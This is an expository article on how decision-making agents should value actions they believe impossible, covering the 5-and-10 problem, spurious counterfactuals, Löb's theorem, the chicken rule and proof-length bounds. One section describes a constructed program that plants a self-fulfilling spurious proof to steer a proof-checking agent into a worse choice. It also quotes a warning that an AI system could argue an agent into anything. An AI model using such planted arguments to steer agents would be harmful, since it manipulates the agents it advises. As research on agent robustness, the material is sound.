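# How Agents Should Value Situations They Believe Cannot Occur

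## Why a choosing agent must value what it will not do

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, the agent assigns a value to each available action and takes the one with the highest value. Since it takes only one action, the other values belong to actions that never happen. This usually causes no trouble. A person choosing between the train and the bus can imagine both journeys, and either could happen. But if the agent can work out beforehand which action it will take, the others are impossible as far as it can tell. Logic and probability theory don't determine what value the agent should give these actions, and valuing them badly can make it choose badly.

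### Five dollars or ten

In the standard example, a program called A must take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it values only money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the problem as two programs in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. The universe program, U, returns 10 if A outputs 10 and 5 if A outputs 5. A has the full source code of both programs, including its own.

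The example grew out of work on updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to choose the policy that looked best before it observed anything. The first warning that a program of this kind can go wrong came from Benja Fallenstein, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Fallenstein later wrote up the problem in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, as part of a research workshop in December 2013.

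A should take the 10. But A is deterministic, so it has only one output, and one of the two sentences "A outputs 5" and "A outputs 10" is false. That sentence is mathematically false, like 7 × 8 = 54, because anyone who traces the code to the end gets the other answer. If A in fact takes the 5, then asking what would happen if it took the 10 means asking about a situation in which arithmetic breaks down. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, concede that the question looks ill-defined at a glance, but point out that a decision procedure inside a deterministic world still faces it.

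One way to value taking the 10 is to replace A in U with another program that takes it, then compute the result. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this gives correct values wherever the payoff depends only on the action. But somebody must already have marked where the agent sits in the world. An agent in a larger world may have copies elsewhere, or a predictor may be running its code, and Benson-Tilsen is interested in agents that deduce such things themselves. Demski and Garrabrant see dividing the world into the agent and everything else as most of the problem. They use the case because it shows how unclear "the consequences of an action" is even when the agent knows everything about its world and need only pick the larger sum of money, not because they worry that advanced machines will be unable to make this choice.

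### Three senses of "cannot occur"

Some things cannot occur because they are *provably false*, as when there is a proof from stated axioms that A does not output 10. Such proofs exist in principle for any deterministic program that halts, since a step-by-step record of its run shows what it outputs and therefore what it does not. The agent may not be able to find the proof before it acts.

Other things cannot occur in the sense that the agent gives them *probability zero*. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that follows it and knows its own code should also know its own action, and give every alternative probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant note that real agents can run into the same difficulty, even though they fall short of this ideal. Probability zero is a wider category than impossibility because it includes some events that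 can happen. For example, a dart lands on an exact point of the board even though it had probability zero of landing on that point.

Lastly, *the description of the problem* can rule something out. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical deterministic programs each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Either action may be possible on its own, but a mismatch is impossible because the same program cannot give two different answers. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) builds Newcomb's problem the same way. One box holds $1,000. A second holds $1,000,000 if the prediction is that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Slepnev's code, the prediction and the choice are two calls to the same program, so no run ends with the agent taking both boxes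 and finding both full.

An *impossible action* is an option that the agent can prove, or is certain, it will not take. An *impossible outcome* is a combination of action and circumstance that the agent is certain cannot occur. Both can affect a choice. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, holds the twin's move fixed while it varies the agent's own. In Soares and Fallenstein's calculation, if p is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defection wins whatever p is. This calculation uses the payoffs 3 and 0, which no run can produce. Without them, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Many decision theorists nevertheless defend defection, arguing that the agent's choice does not cause the twin's.

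### How the two usual methods break

One way to value an action is to ask which sentence of the form "if I do a, the result is u" is true. The simplest "if" in logic is the material conditional, written a → u. It is false only when a is true and u is false, so when a is false, it is true for every u. If A takes the 5, then "A takes the 10 → U returns 10" is true, and so are the versions where U returns 0 or a million. Slepnev says it is true in such a universe that a different choice would have made Santa appear, and adds that facts like this are also provable in any computable universe.

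The proofs rely on the *principle of explosion*, the rule of classical logic that everything follows from a contradiction. Given B, "B or C" follows for any C. Given not-B as well, C must be true. Once A's axioms refute "A takes the 10", assuming that A takes it produces a contradiction, so "if A takes the 10, its payoff is X" is provable for every X. Benson-Tilsen objects that such a conditional is true only by accident, because its truth doesn't depend on what happens to agents that take the action. These conditionals are usually called *spurious counterfactuals*.

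The other common method works with probabilities. The value of action a is the conditional expectation E[U | a], which averages the payoffs using their probabilities given a:

P(u | a) = P(u and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it will not do a, then P(a) = 0. The numerator is then 0 too, so the fraction is 0/0. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises this as an objection to evidential decision theory, which values actions this way. The fraction gives no answer where the material conditional gave too many, but the two failures are closely related. The definition can be rewritten as P(u | a) × P(a) = P(u and a), which for an impossible action becomes x × 0 = 0. Every number x satisfies that equation, so probability theory allows any value for the action without determining which one to use.

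Newer work still faces this difficulty. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and that treat those actions as evidence about other agents. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine a similar agent and note that the formula for what follows an action is well defined only if the agent's probability distribution is positive everywhere, as theirs is. Positive probability avoids dividing zero by zero, but it does not guarantee that the resulting number is sensible.

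This matters because the arbitrary value can affect the decision. Suppose A accepts "if I take the 10, I get 0". It then takes the 5, which makes that sentence true. No later observation contradicts it, and Demski and Garrabrant stress that further thought does not correct the error either. Whether a reasonable-looking agent could ever get into this position is a question about proofs, and the answer depends on a theorem from the 1950s.

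### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It has a few axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus induction: if a statement is true of 0, and its being true of any number implies that it is true of the next, then it is true of every number. PA can also be used to reason about programs, because a text can be coded as a number, much as a computer stores a file as a string of binary digits. A claim about what a program outputs then becomes a claim about numbers, and so does a claim about which sentences have proofs, including proofs in PA itself. Logicians write □S to mean that S is provable in PA.

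The argument relies mainly on three facts about the box, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists. If PA proves S, it also proves □S. PA proves that if "S → T" and S are both provable, then T is provable too. And PA proves that if S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable.

By *Löb's theorem*, if PA proves □S → S ("if S is provable, then S"), then PA proves S. Graham Priest explains in Inference (2021) why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so □S → S holds for every sentence S. Yet PA can prove □S → S only when it can also prove S.

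To prove this, suppose PA proves □S → S. We can use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

1. Working inside PA, suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, since that is what L amounts to. "L is provable" is provable too, by the third fact. Together they make S provable. So PA proves □L → □S.
2. PA proves □S → S by assumption. Chaining this to step 1, PA proves □L → S.
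3. But □L → S is what L amounts to. So PA proves L.
4. Having proved L, PA also proves □L, and with step 2 it proves S.

Now let S be the false statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to saying that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that every statement is derivable in an inconsistent system, so a proof that some sentence is unprovable would also establish consistency. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable, and an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that PA does not refute the action it is considering.

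Löb's theorem matters to agents because an agent's behaviour can depend on what it proves. If a proof of S would lead the agent to make S true, then "if S is provable, then S" may be provable, and S then follows by the theorem. Patrick LaVictoire gives much the same reason why the theorem often appears in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes a passage in which he describes the theorem as showing the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

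### Agents that search for proofs

For each action a, a *proof-based agent* searches for a PA proof of "A outputs a → U returns u", for some payoff u, and then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The search has no length limit, so the models usually give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists. The agent serves as a definition of choosing well and is not meant to be built.

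Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it starts with the payoff 3 and finds no proof that either action yields it. It then tries 2, proves that cooperating yields 2 because the twin runs the same code, and cooperates. The design's great attraction is that nobody has to tell the agent where its twin is.

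In the 5-and-10 problem, the two correct conditionals are easy to prove from the text of U alone. But the agent may prove a spurious one first, and for some ways of writing the agent, Löb's theorem guarantees that it takes the 5.

### Conditionals about the impossible

The proof-based agent uses the material conditional in place of the ordinary "if I did this, that would happen". Philosophers call such an ordinary conditional a *counterpossible* when its first half is impossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false.

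According to *vacuism*, both are true, as are all other counterpossibles. *Non-vacuism* holds that some counterpossibles are false. If A takes the 5, then "if A took the 10, it would get 10" and "if A took the 10, it would get 0" are both counterpossibles. Under vacuism both are true, so neither could guide a choice. Under non-vacuism counterpossibles could guide a choice, but this requires a rule for telling the true ones from the false, and in 2015 Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method fit for use in decision theory.

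An agent can handle impossible actions in several ways. It can rank an impossible action as worst, so that an option it has ruled out stays ruled out. It can rank the action as best, so that a proof that it won't take an action gives it a reason to take it. It can keep every action possible by defying any proof about its own choice or by occasionally acting at random. It can look for conditionals about the impossible that are not just vacuously true. Under functional decision theory, it asks what would follow if its algorithm gave a different answer wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. It can also exclude impossible outcomes from the comparison. An agent that plans for the worst case can assign infinite reward to any outcome in which a prediction of its behaviour fails, so that such an outcome is never the worst one.

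## Counting the impossible action as worst

An agent that has ruled out an action could give it a very low value. It will never take the action, so it will never learn what the action would yield. If A has proved that it takes the 5, whether it values taking the 10 at 10, 0 or minus a million hardly seems to matter.

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) makes a more careful version of this case. It describes a proof-based agent that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, never believes anything false, and always gets the payoff it expects. Most of the material conditionals the agent proves are about actions it won't take, and these are true because their first halves are false. The agent acts on only one conditional, and by acting it makes the first half true. Since it has proved the whole conditional, the second half, which states the payoff, is true as well.

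This shows that the agent gets what it expects, but not that it couldn't have got more. A comment under Slepnev's post describes a world where action 1 yields 1000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent's estimator gives 99% probability to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and to "if I take action 2, I get 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are now true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1. Grading the estimator on how much probability it gave to false sentences would therefore reveal no fault in these two answers, even though they led the agent to get 995 less than it could have.

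So a low value for a ruled-out action is harmless if the agent ruled it out for some other reason, but in this example the agent ruled it out because of the low value. A proof-based agent can fall into the same circular reasoning even if nobody gives it a bad estimate.

### How the agent proves that it takes the 5

Benson-Tilsen gives the derivation for proof-based agents like the one in Slepnev's 2011 *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Slepnev's agent starts with a step called the chicken rule, which is meant to prevent the failure described below.

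Suppose the agent tries the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. It starts with a payoff of 5 for taking the 5 and a payoff of 0 for taking the 10. "A = 5" means that the agent takes the 5, and □ means "PA proves that", as before.

1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5. This follows from the code of U.
2. PA proves □(A = 5 → U = 5). Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable.
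3. PA proves that the agent finds the proof of "A = 5 → U = 5". This step uses the search order.
4. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A = 5). This is trivial, but it introduces the supposition that the agent provably takes the 5.
5. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10). The agent has only one output, so a proof that it takes the 5 gives a proof that it doesn't take the 10.
6. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0). This follows by the principle of explosion.
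7. PA proves that if □(A = 5), the agent finds the proof of "A = 10 → U = 0". This step also uses the search order.
8. PA proves □(A = 5) → A = 5. Under the supposition, the agent has a payoff of 5 for the 5 and a payoff of 0 for the 10, so it takes the 5.
9. PA proves A = 5, by Löb's theorem.

Up to line 8, PA has proved only what the agent does if there is a proof that it takes the 5. That alone wouldn't show that the agent takes the 5, since there might be no such proof. But line 8 has the form "if S is provable, then S", so by Löb's theorem PA proves S. If PA is sound, the agent therefore takes the 5. Any payoff below 5 would work in place of 0, as long as the agent tries it first.

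### What the agent must know about its own search

Lines 3 and 7 both infer that the agent finds a proof from the fact that the proof exists. The halting oracle partly justifies this inference, because an agent with the oracle never misses a proof. But the agent keeps only one payoff for each action, so PA must also prove that the agent doesn't keep a different one.

The danger in line 7 is that there are too many proofs. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, it also proves "A = 10 → U = u" for every u, including 10 and a million. The agent keeps 0 because it tries 0 first, and PA can prove that it keeps 0 because the order is written in the agent's code.

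In line 3, PA must prove that the agent doesn't keep a wrong payoff for the 5. No wrong payoff is provable, but PA cannot prove that, since a consistent PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. Line 3 doesn't depend on such a proof, because the agent tries the payoff 5 first and has its answer before it tries any other.

The same argument does not prove that the agent takes the 10. Suppose it is provable that A = 10. Then "A = 5 → U = 0" is provable by explosion, and an agent that valued the 5 at 0 and the 10 at 10 would take the 10. But for the 5, this agent tries the payoff 5 first and finds a proof, so it never tries 0. For the 10 it tries 0 first, and PA cannot prove that this attempt fails. Both steps that use the search order therefore fail, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied. As Benson-Tilsen points out, the argument has to fail for one of the two actions, since otherwise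 PA would prove both A = 5 and A = 10 and be inconsistent. An agent that tried 0 first for the 5 and 10 first for the 10 would provably take the 10. That is the right answer, but the agent would still reach it by assigning a spurious value to the 5.

A later post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, doubts that the argument works for agents in general. An agent that stops at the first proof favouring either bill would have to show that it reaches the spurious proof before any proof favouring the 10, and the post argues that it cannot. An agent could instead look for one particular bad sentence and ignore everything else, but according to the post, that agent would fail by design because it can only take the 5 or search forever.

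This is a fair objection to the claim that every proof-searching agent takes the 5, but some quite ordinary designs fall between these two. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant spends a limited time looking for a proof that the 5 pays more than the 10. It takes the 5 if it finds one and the 10 if it doesn't. A proof that favours the 10 doesn't stop the search, so PA need not show that there is no such proof. Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, U outputs 0". If P has a proof within the agent's reach, the agent finds it and takes the 5, and that makes P true. So "if P is provable, then P" is provable, and by Löb's theorem so is P. (The time limit complicates this slightly.)

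Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by making the 10 the default, but the design isn't far-fetched. Fallenstein notes that realistic agents usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is best, and considers a more modest agent called a meliorizer. It has a fallback option and abandons it only if it can prove, within a time limit, that another action yields more. If the fallback is taking the 10, the agent may prove that taking the 10 yields 1 and switch to the 5.

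A satisficer avoids the problem. It accepts any action it can prove will yield at least a fixed amount, say 7. It needs a conditional only about the action it takes, and taking that action makes the "if" part true. If it could prove that taking the 5 yields at least 7, it would take the 5 and get 5, so a sound system contains no such proof. Fallenstein concludes that the problem comes from comparing actions, because a comparison needs a value for the action the agent rejects.

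### Why nothing corrects the mistake

After A takes the 5, it receives 5, as it expected, and learns nothing about the 10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this can happen with any way of valuing actions. If an agent values an action too low, it doesn't take the action, and so may never get the evidence that would raise that value. Someone who wrongly believes a restaurant is bad, and so never eats there, is in much the same position.

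But the belief about the restaurant is false, and a friend who has eaten there could correct it. The sentence "if A takes the 10, U returns 0" is true, because A doesn't take the 10. If A rechecks its proof, it will find no mistake. It can even prove the correct sentence, "if A takes the 10, U returns 10", from the code of U. The two sentences don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that A doesn't take the 10.

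Thinking longer can therefore lead an agent to a worse choice. Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the 10 unless its search is long enough to find the spurious proof, in which case it takes the 5. Doubt about the situation may not prevent this mistake, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

### A program that plants the proof

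In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev shows that somebody could exploit this weakness. The agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action a pays u and that not taking a pays at most u, the agent takes a. Otherwise it works out the problem itself. This looks safe because the agent acts only on arguments it has checked. The agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and 10 if it does anything else.

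A bad proof has to describe what the agent does when given that same proof. If an attacker wrote it out in full, it would have to contain itself, so it could never be long enough. Slepnev avoids this with a short program, Q, that outputs the proof, so the proof can mention Q instead of containing itself. Let X be the sentence "if A takes action 1 when given Q's output, U returns 5, and if it doesn't, U returns at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof.

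Suppose that X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, and the agent checks it, accepts it and takes action 1. The world returns 5, so the first part of X is true. The second part is true because the agent took action 1. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

Vladimir Nesov comments that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs, and that this "motivated skepticism" is enough to make the spurious one come true. He warns that if an agent acts on whatever a question-answering AI system can prove, the system can argue the agent into doing anything. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent can't use just any source of valid arguments.

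The attack works only on an agent willing to act on a proof it is given, and Q needs exponential time because it goes through all proofs in order. Another commenter in the same discussion asked whether anyone could write a world in which an ordinary agent, searching proofs by length, was certain to reach a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know, and found gaps in the attempts that followed. One proposer withdrew their attempt after noticing that its world would never pay any agent 10.

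An ordinary search can still go wrong by accident. Suppose the world has to do a long calculation before it pays the 10. A natural proof that the 10 is better has to follow the whole calculation. The spurious proof doesn't have to include it, since that proof is about a branch of the program that never runs, so it stays about as short. Slepnev warns that a designer might innocently make the agent look first at actions likely to have short proofs, which would lead it to the spurious one. Demski and Garrabrant note that in the plain 5-and-10 problem, a search that starts with the shortest proofs takes the 10, because both correct conditionals are very easy to prove. The same search can fail if the world is hard enough to predict.

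### Whether a limit on proof length helps

Any program we actually run has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Löb's theorem, as usually stated, is about proofs of any length, so it might seem not to apply to an agent that considers only proofs of up to, say, a million characters.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem for limited searches. Write □ₙS for "S has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as the length limit of an agent's search, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

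If PA proves "for every k, if □f(k) p(k), then p(k)", there is a threshold K such that PA proves "for every k greater than K, p(k)".

"Fast enough" depends on how much longer a proof becomes when PA has to prove that the proof exists. Critch expects that in a well-designed theorem prover, the new length will be proportional to the length of the original proof. In that case f only needs to outgrow the logarithm of k, which is a very weak condition. The logarithm appears because writing down k takes about log k digits.

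Critch's main example is a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma against opponents whose code it can read. It looks for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. For large k, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. One would expect them to defect, because each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so neither search should find a proof within the limit. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them reached the right answer by a valid argument. The copies cooperate because the theorem applies to FairBot: if it can prove within k characters that it cooperates with its copy, then it does cooperate.

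The theorem applies in the same way to Demski and Garrabrant's agent. Let p(k) be the sentence P from above, for an agent that searches proofs of up to k characters. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the agent finds it and takes the 5, so p(k) is true. By the theorem, p(k) is then true for every k above some threshold. The agent must take the 5 above that threshold, because if it took the 10, U would return 10 rather than 0 and p(k) would be false.

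A low enough limit protects this agent, because it then falls back on the 10. But the theorem shows only that a threshold exists, and a low limit also keeps the agent from finding useful proofs. In a world with a long calculation, a limit could rule out the natural proof but still allow the spurious one. In 2011, Slepnev objected that the limit is a "magic constant" that nobody can work out from the world's code alone.

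Proof length might also help tell spurious conditionals from genuine ones. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 model suggested calling "if P, then Q" silly when its shortest proof works by proving that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replied that tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could make this test fall into Löbian traps too. The commenter also suggested trusting any conditional provable in PA without using the agent's code. But the agent would then need to know already which parts of the world are copies of itself, and Slepnev's agent has to find that out.

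Garrabrant made an informal conjecture of a similar kind about proof length, and *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a case against it. The universe pays 5 for action 2. For action 1 it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

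1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 pays 10, because the agent takes action 1 only in that case.
2. PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, since a record of the agent's run is a proof of what it does.
3. So PA proves that the universe pays 10. The universe pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the universe pays 0.

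The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Here PA never proves that the agent won't take action 1, because that would mean proving that some sentence is unprovable. So a conditional about an action can be provable and badly misleading even when the agent cannot rule out that action.

### A person who knows they will take the 10

People don't seem to have this trouble. In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of part of their survey, Konstantin Surkov objects that people also reason about their own actions and take the 10 without difficulty. He asks what part of human decision-making can't be formalized.

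Demski answers by imagining a person who knows that they will take the 10 dollars and wonders what would happen if they took the 5. If they think only about the money, they conclude that they would have 5 dollars. If they also think about themselves, they might conclude that they would have to be blind, because they aren't the sort of person who would take the 5. This prediction is absurd but harmless, because they still see that taking the 5 would be worse, and they take the 10.

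The proof-based agent is in the same position with the bills swapped. It takes the 5, knows that it takes the 5, and makes an absurd prediction about the 10. Demski thinks it would be hard for a person to end up in this position, but finds that formal reasoners do so easily, especially those that reason about themselves the same way they reason about the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant take this as a sign that human decision-making involves something nobody yet understands.

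One difference is how the person and the agent know which action they will take. The person knows that they will take the 10 because they have compared 10 dollars with 5, and the odd thoughts about blindness come afterwards. In Benson-Tilsen's derivation, the agent values the 10 at 0 because of a proof that it takes the 5, and it takes the 5 because it values the 10 at 0. Ranking the ruled-out action as worst does the person no harm, since the 5 is worse, but the agent loses 5 dollars because this ranking is what made it rule out the 10.

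## Counting the impossible action as best

An agent could instead give the highest possible value to any action it has proved it won't take. If its axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, it never finds such a proof and so never uses this absurd value. Suppose A proved that it wouldn't take the 10. It would then value the 10 at a million and take it, so its axioms would have proved something false, which sound axioms can't do.

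### The chicken rule

The most direct version of this idea is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action takes that action at once. Vladimir Nesov worked it out in April 2011, phrasing it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year, Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* described an agent that applies the rule first, checking each action and taking any that its axioms prove it will not take. If there are none, the agent looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent has no answer.

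The name comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The agent in effect threatens to make its own axioms wrong if they settle its choice in advance.

Slepnev uses the rule to show that the agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. PA proves from the code of the universe alone that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. Suppose PA also proved a spurious second payoff, such as that taking one box yields 42. The payoff can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take just one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take just one box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it proves no second payoff, and the agent gets the 1,000,000. In the 5-and-10 problem, a proof that taking the 10 yields 0 would likewise let PA prove that the agent doesn't take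 the 10, so no such proof exists.

Since the axioms don't refute any action, we can add "A takes the 10" to them without creating a contradiction, so the principle of explosion doesn't apply. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Nesov noted that the rule therefore gives a consistent theory of what follows from each action, but on reflection found this less interesting. Replacing the agent's program with an equivalent one that the axioms can't analyse would also give a consistent theory, though that again requires knowing where all the agent's copies are.

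The argument needs axioms that are sound, not just consistent. Slepnev originally wrote that breaking the rule would make the axioms inconsistent, but corrected this after a reader objected. For example, let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent if PA is. Suppose an agent using T checks the 10 first and the 5 second.

1. T proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves that T is inconsistent, and hence that T proves everything. In particular, T proves that there is a T-proof of "A doesn't take the 10".
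2. T therefore proves that the chicken rule makes A take the 10, and so that A doesn't take the 5.
3. T is in fact consistent, so it doesn't also prove that A doesn't take the 10. The agent finds no refutation of the 10 and goes on to check the 5.
4. It finds that T refutes taking the 5, and takes the 5.

Here the chicken rule costs the agent 5 dollars. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proved more generally that, with two actions, the agent takes whichever one it checks second if its axioms are consistent but prove their own inconsistency.

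Even with sound axioms, the order of the checks can matter when two agents meet. Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and the only difference between them is that the first checks defecting before cooperating and the second does the reverse. PA can't rule out that PA is inconsistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would refute every action, so the first agent would defect and the second would cooperate, for payoffs of 3 and 0. So the only payoff the first agent could prove for defecting is 3, and the only one the second could prove for cooperating is 0. The second agent won't cooperate for 0, because defecting always yields at least 1. But then the first agent can't get 3 by defecting, and a sound PA doesn't prove that it can. The first agent therefore finds no payoff for defecting and has no answer, although each agent would have cooperated with an exact copy of itself.

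### Searching from the best outcome down

The agent in Soares and Fallenstein has no separate chicken rule. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the one it is considering. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action a, then by explosion PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The agent considers that outcome first, so an impossible action automatically gets the top value.

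The agent would then either take a, which is impossible if PA is sound, or take another action that provably leads to the best outcome. In the second case the agent gets the best outcome, so the spurious conditional about a is harmless. If no action provably leads to the best outcome, then PA does not refute any action, and every conditional the agent finds is genuine.

The 5-and-10 problem shows both possibilities. The outcomes are 10 and 5, in that order. Suppose the agent considers taking the 10 before taking the 5. It proves that taking the 10 yields 10, and takes it. This run is short enough for PA to prove that the agent doesn't take the 5, and therefore to prove every claim about what taking the 5 would yield, but the agent has already stopped searching.

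Now suppose the agent considers the 5 first. It looks for a proof that taking the 5 yields 10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the 5, such a proof would exist, but the agent would then find it and take the 5. A sound PA therefore contains neither proof. The agent moves on to the 10 and takes it. This time PA can't prove that the agent takes the 10, because that would require proving that the first search fails, and a consistent PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable.

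### Agents with limited time

Both of these agents need a halting oracle. A version that can run on a computer uses a trick from J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel's sentence amounts to "this sentence has no proof", and Rosser's to "if this sentence has a proof, its negation has a shorter one". The agent also compares proof lengths. For each action *a*, it goes through the proofs of PA in order of length. If it finds a proof that *a* yields some payoff, it records the payoff, checks the remaining proofs of that length, and moves to the next action. If it finds a proof that it won't take *a*, it takes *a* at once.

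Suppose that the shortest proof giving a payoff for *a* has n characters. Then PA has no proof of n characters or fewer that the agent doesn't take *a*. If it had one, the agent would find it and take *a* after finitely many steps. PA can check any finite run, so it would also prove that the agent does take *a*, and would be inconsistent. This version therefore only assumes that PA is consistent.

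But this doesn't show that the recorded payoff is correct. A spurious conditional might have a shorter proof than any refutation of a that the agent's search would reach. The agent can reduce this risk by looking for refutations a little longer than n, and Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calculates how much longer is enough. Suppose the correct conditional for each action has a proof of at most L characters. If a spurious conditional did too, joining the two proofs would refute the action in slightly more than 2L characters. The agent should therefore first search for refutations up to that length, and take any action it finds refuted. If the correct proofs in the 5-and-10 problem took at most 1,000 characters, a search up to about 2,100 characters should exclude every spurious payoff the agent could find before deciding.

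The designer has to know L to set the limit. A commenter pointed out that changing the limit also changes the agent's code, which could make proofs about the agent longer, so some designs might have no sufficient limit. Nesov agreed that this could happen. The design needs an upper bound L that still holds after the designer extends the search.

### The value an agent tries first

An agent that assigns the worst possible value to an action it believes impossible can get trapped, while assigning the best possible value protects it. Benson-Tilsen works out the cases in between for the oracle agent that took the 5 because of Löb's theorem. This agent keeps the first payoff it can prove for each action, numbers its actions a₁ to aₙ, and breaks ties in favour of the higher number.

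Let fᵢ be the first payoff the agent tries for aᵢ, and let uᵢ be the payoff aᵢ actually yields. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that PA proves the correct conditional for every action.

The agent keeps either fᵢ or uᵢ, whatever the rest of the order is. PA proves the correct conditional, so the agent keeps uᵢ unless it has already found a proof of some other payoff. But if PA proves two different payoffs for aᵢ, it refutes aᵢ and so proves every payoff for aᵢ, including fᵢ. In that case the agent keeps fᵢ, because it tried fᵢ first. An impossible action therefore gets the first value the agent tries for it.

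Benson-Tilsen's definitions need a rule for ties. One payoff *ranks higher* than another if it is larger, or if they are equal and it belongs to the action with the higher number. Then:

- aₖ is *above* aᵢ if uₖ ranks higher than uᵢ. Otherwise aₖ is *below* aᵢ.
- aₖ *dominates* aᵢ if uₖ and fₖ both rank higher than fᵢ.
- aₖ is *safe* if it dominates every action above it, and no action below it dominates it.

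The theorem is that exactly one action is safe, and that the agent takes it.

The agent values an impossible aᵢ at fᵢ. Domination is the important definition because if aₖ dominates aᵢ, the agent prefers aₖ to an impossible aᵢ whether it values aₖ at uₖ or fₖ, the only two options.

In the 5-and-10 problem, taking the 5 has a true value of 5 and taking the 10 has a true value of 10. Suppose taking the 10 has the higher number. Then taking the 5 is safe if it dominates taking the 10, and otherwise taking the 10 is safe. Taking the 5 dominates taking the 10 only if both its true value and its first value rank higher than the first value of taking the 10.

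| First value for the 5 | First value for the 10 | Does the 5 dominate the 10? | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes, 5 and 1 both exceed 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | No, 5 is less than 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | No, 1 is less than 3 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | Yes, 5 and 7 both exceed 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | No, the tie goes to the 10 | 10 |

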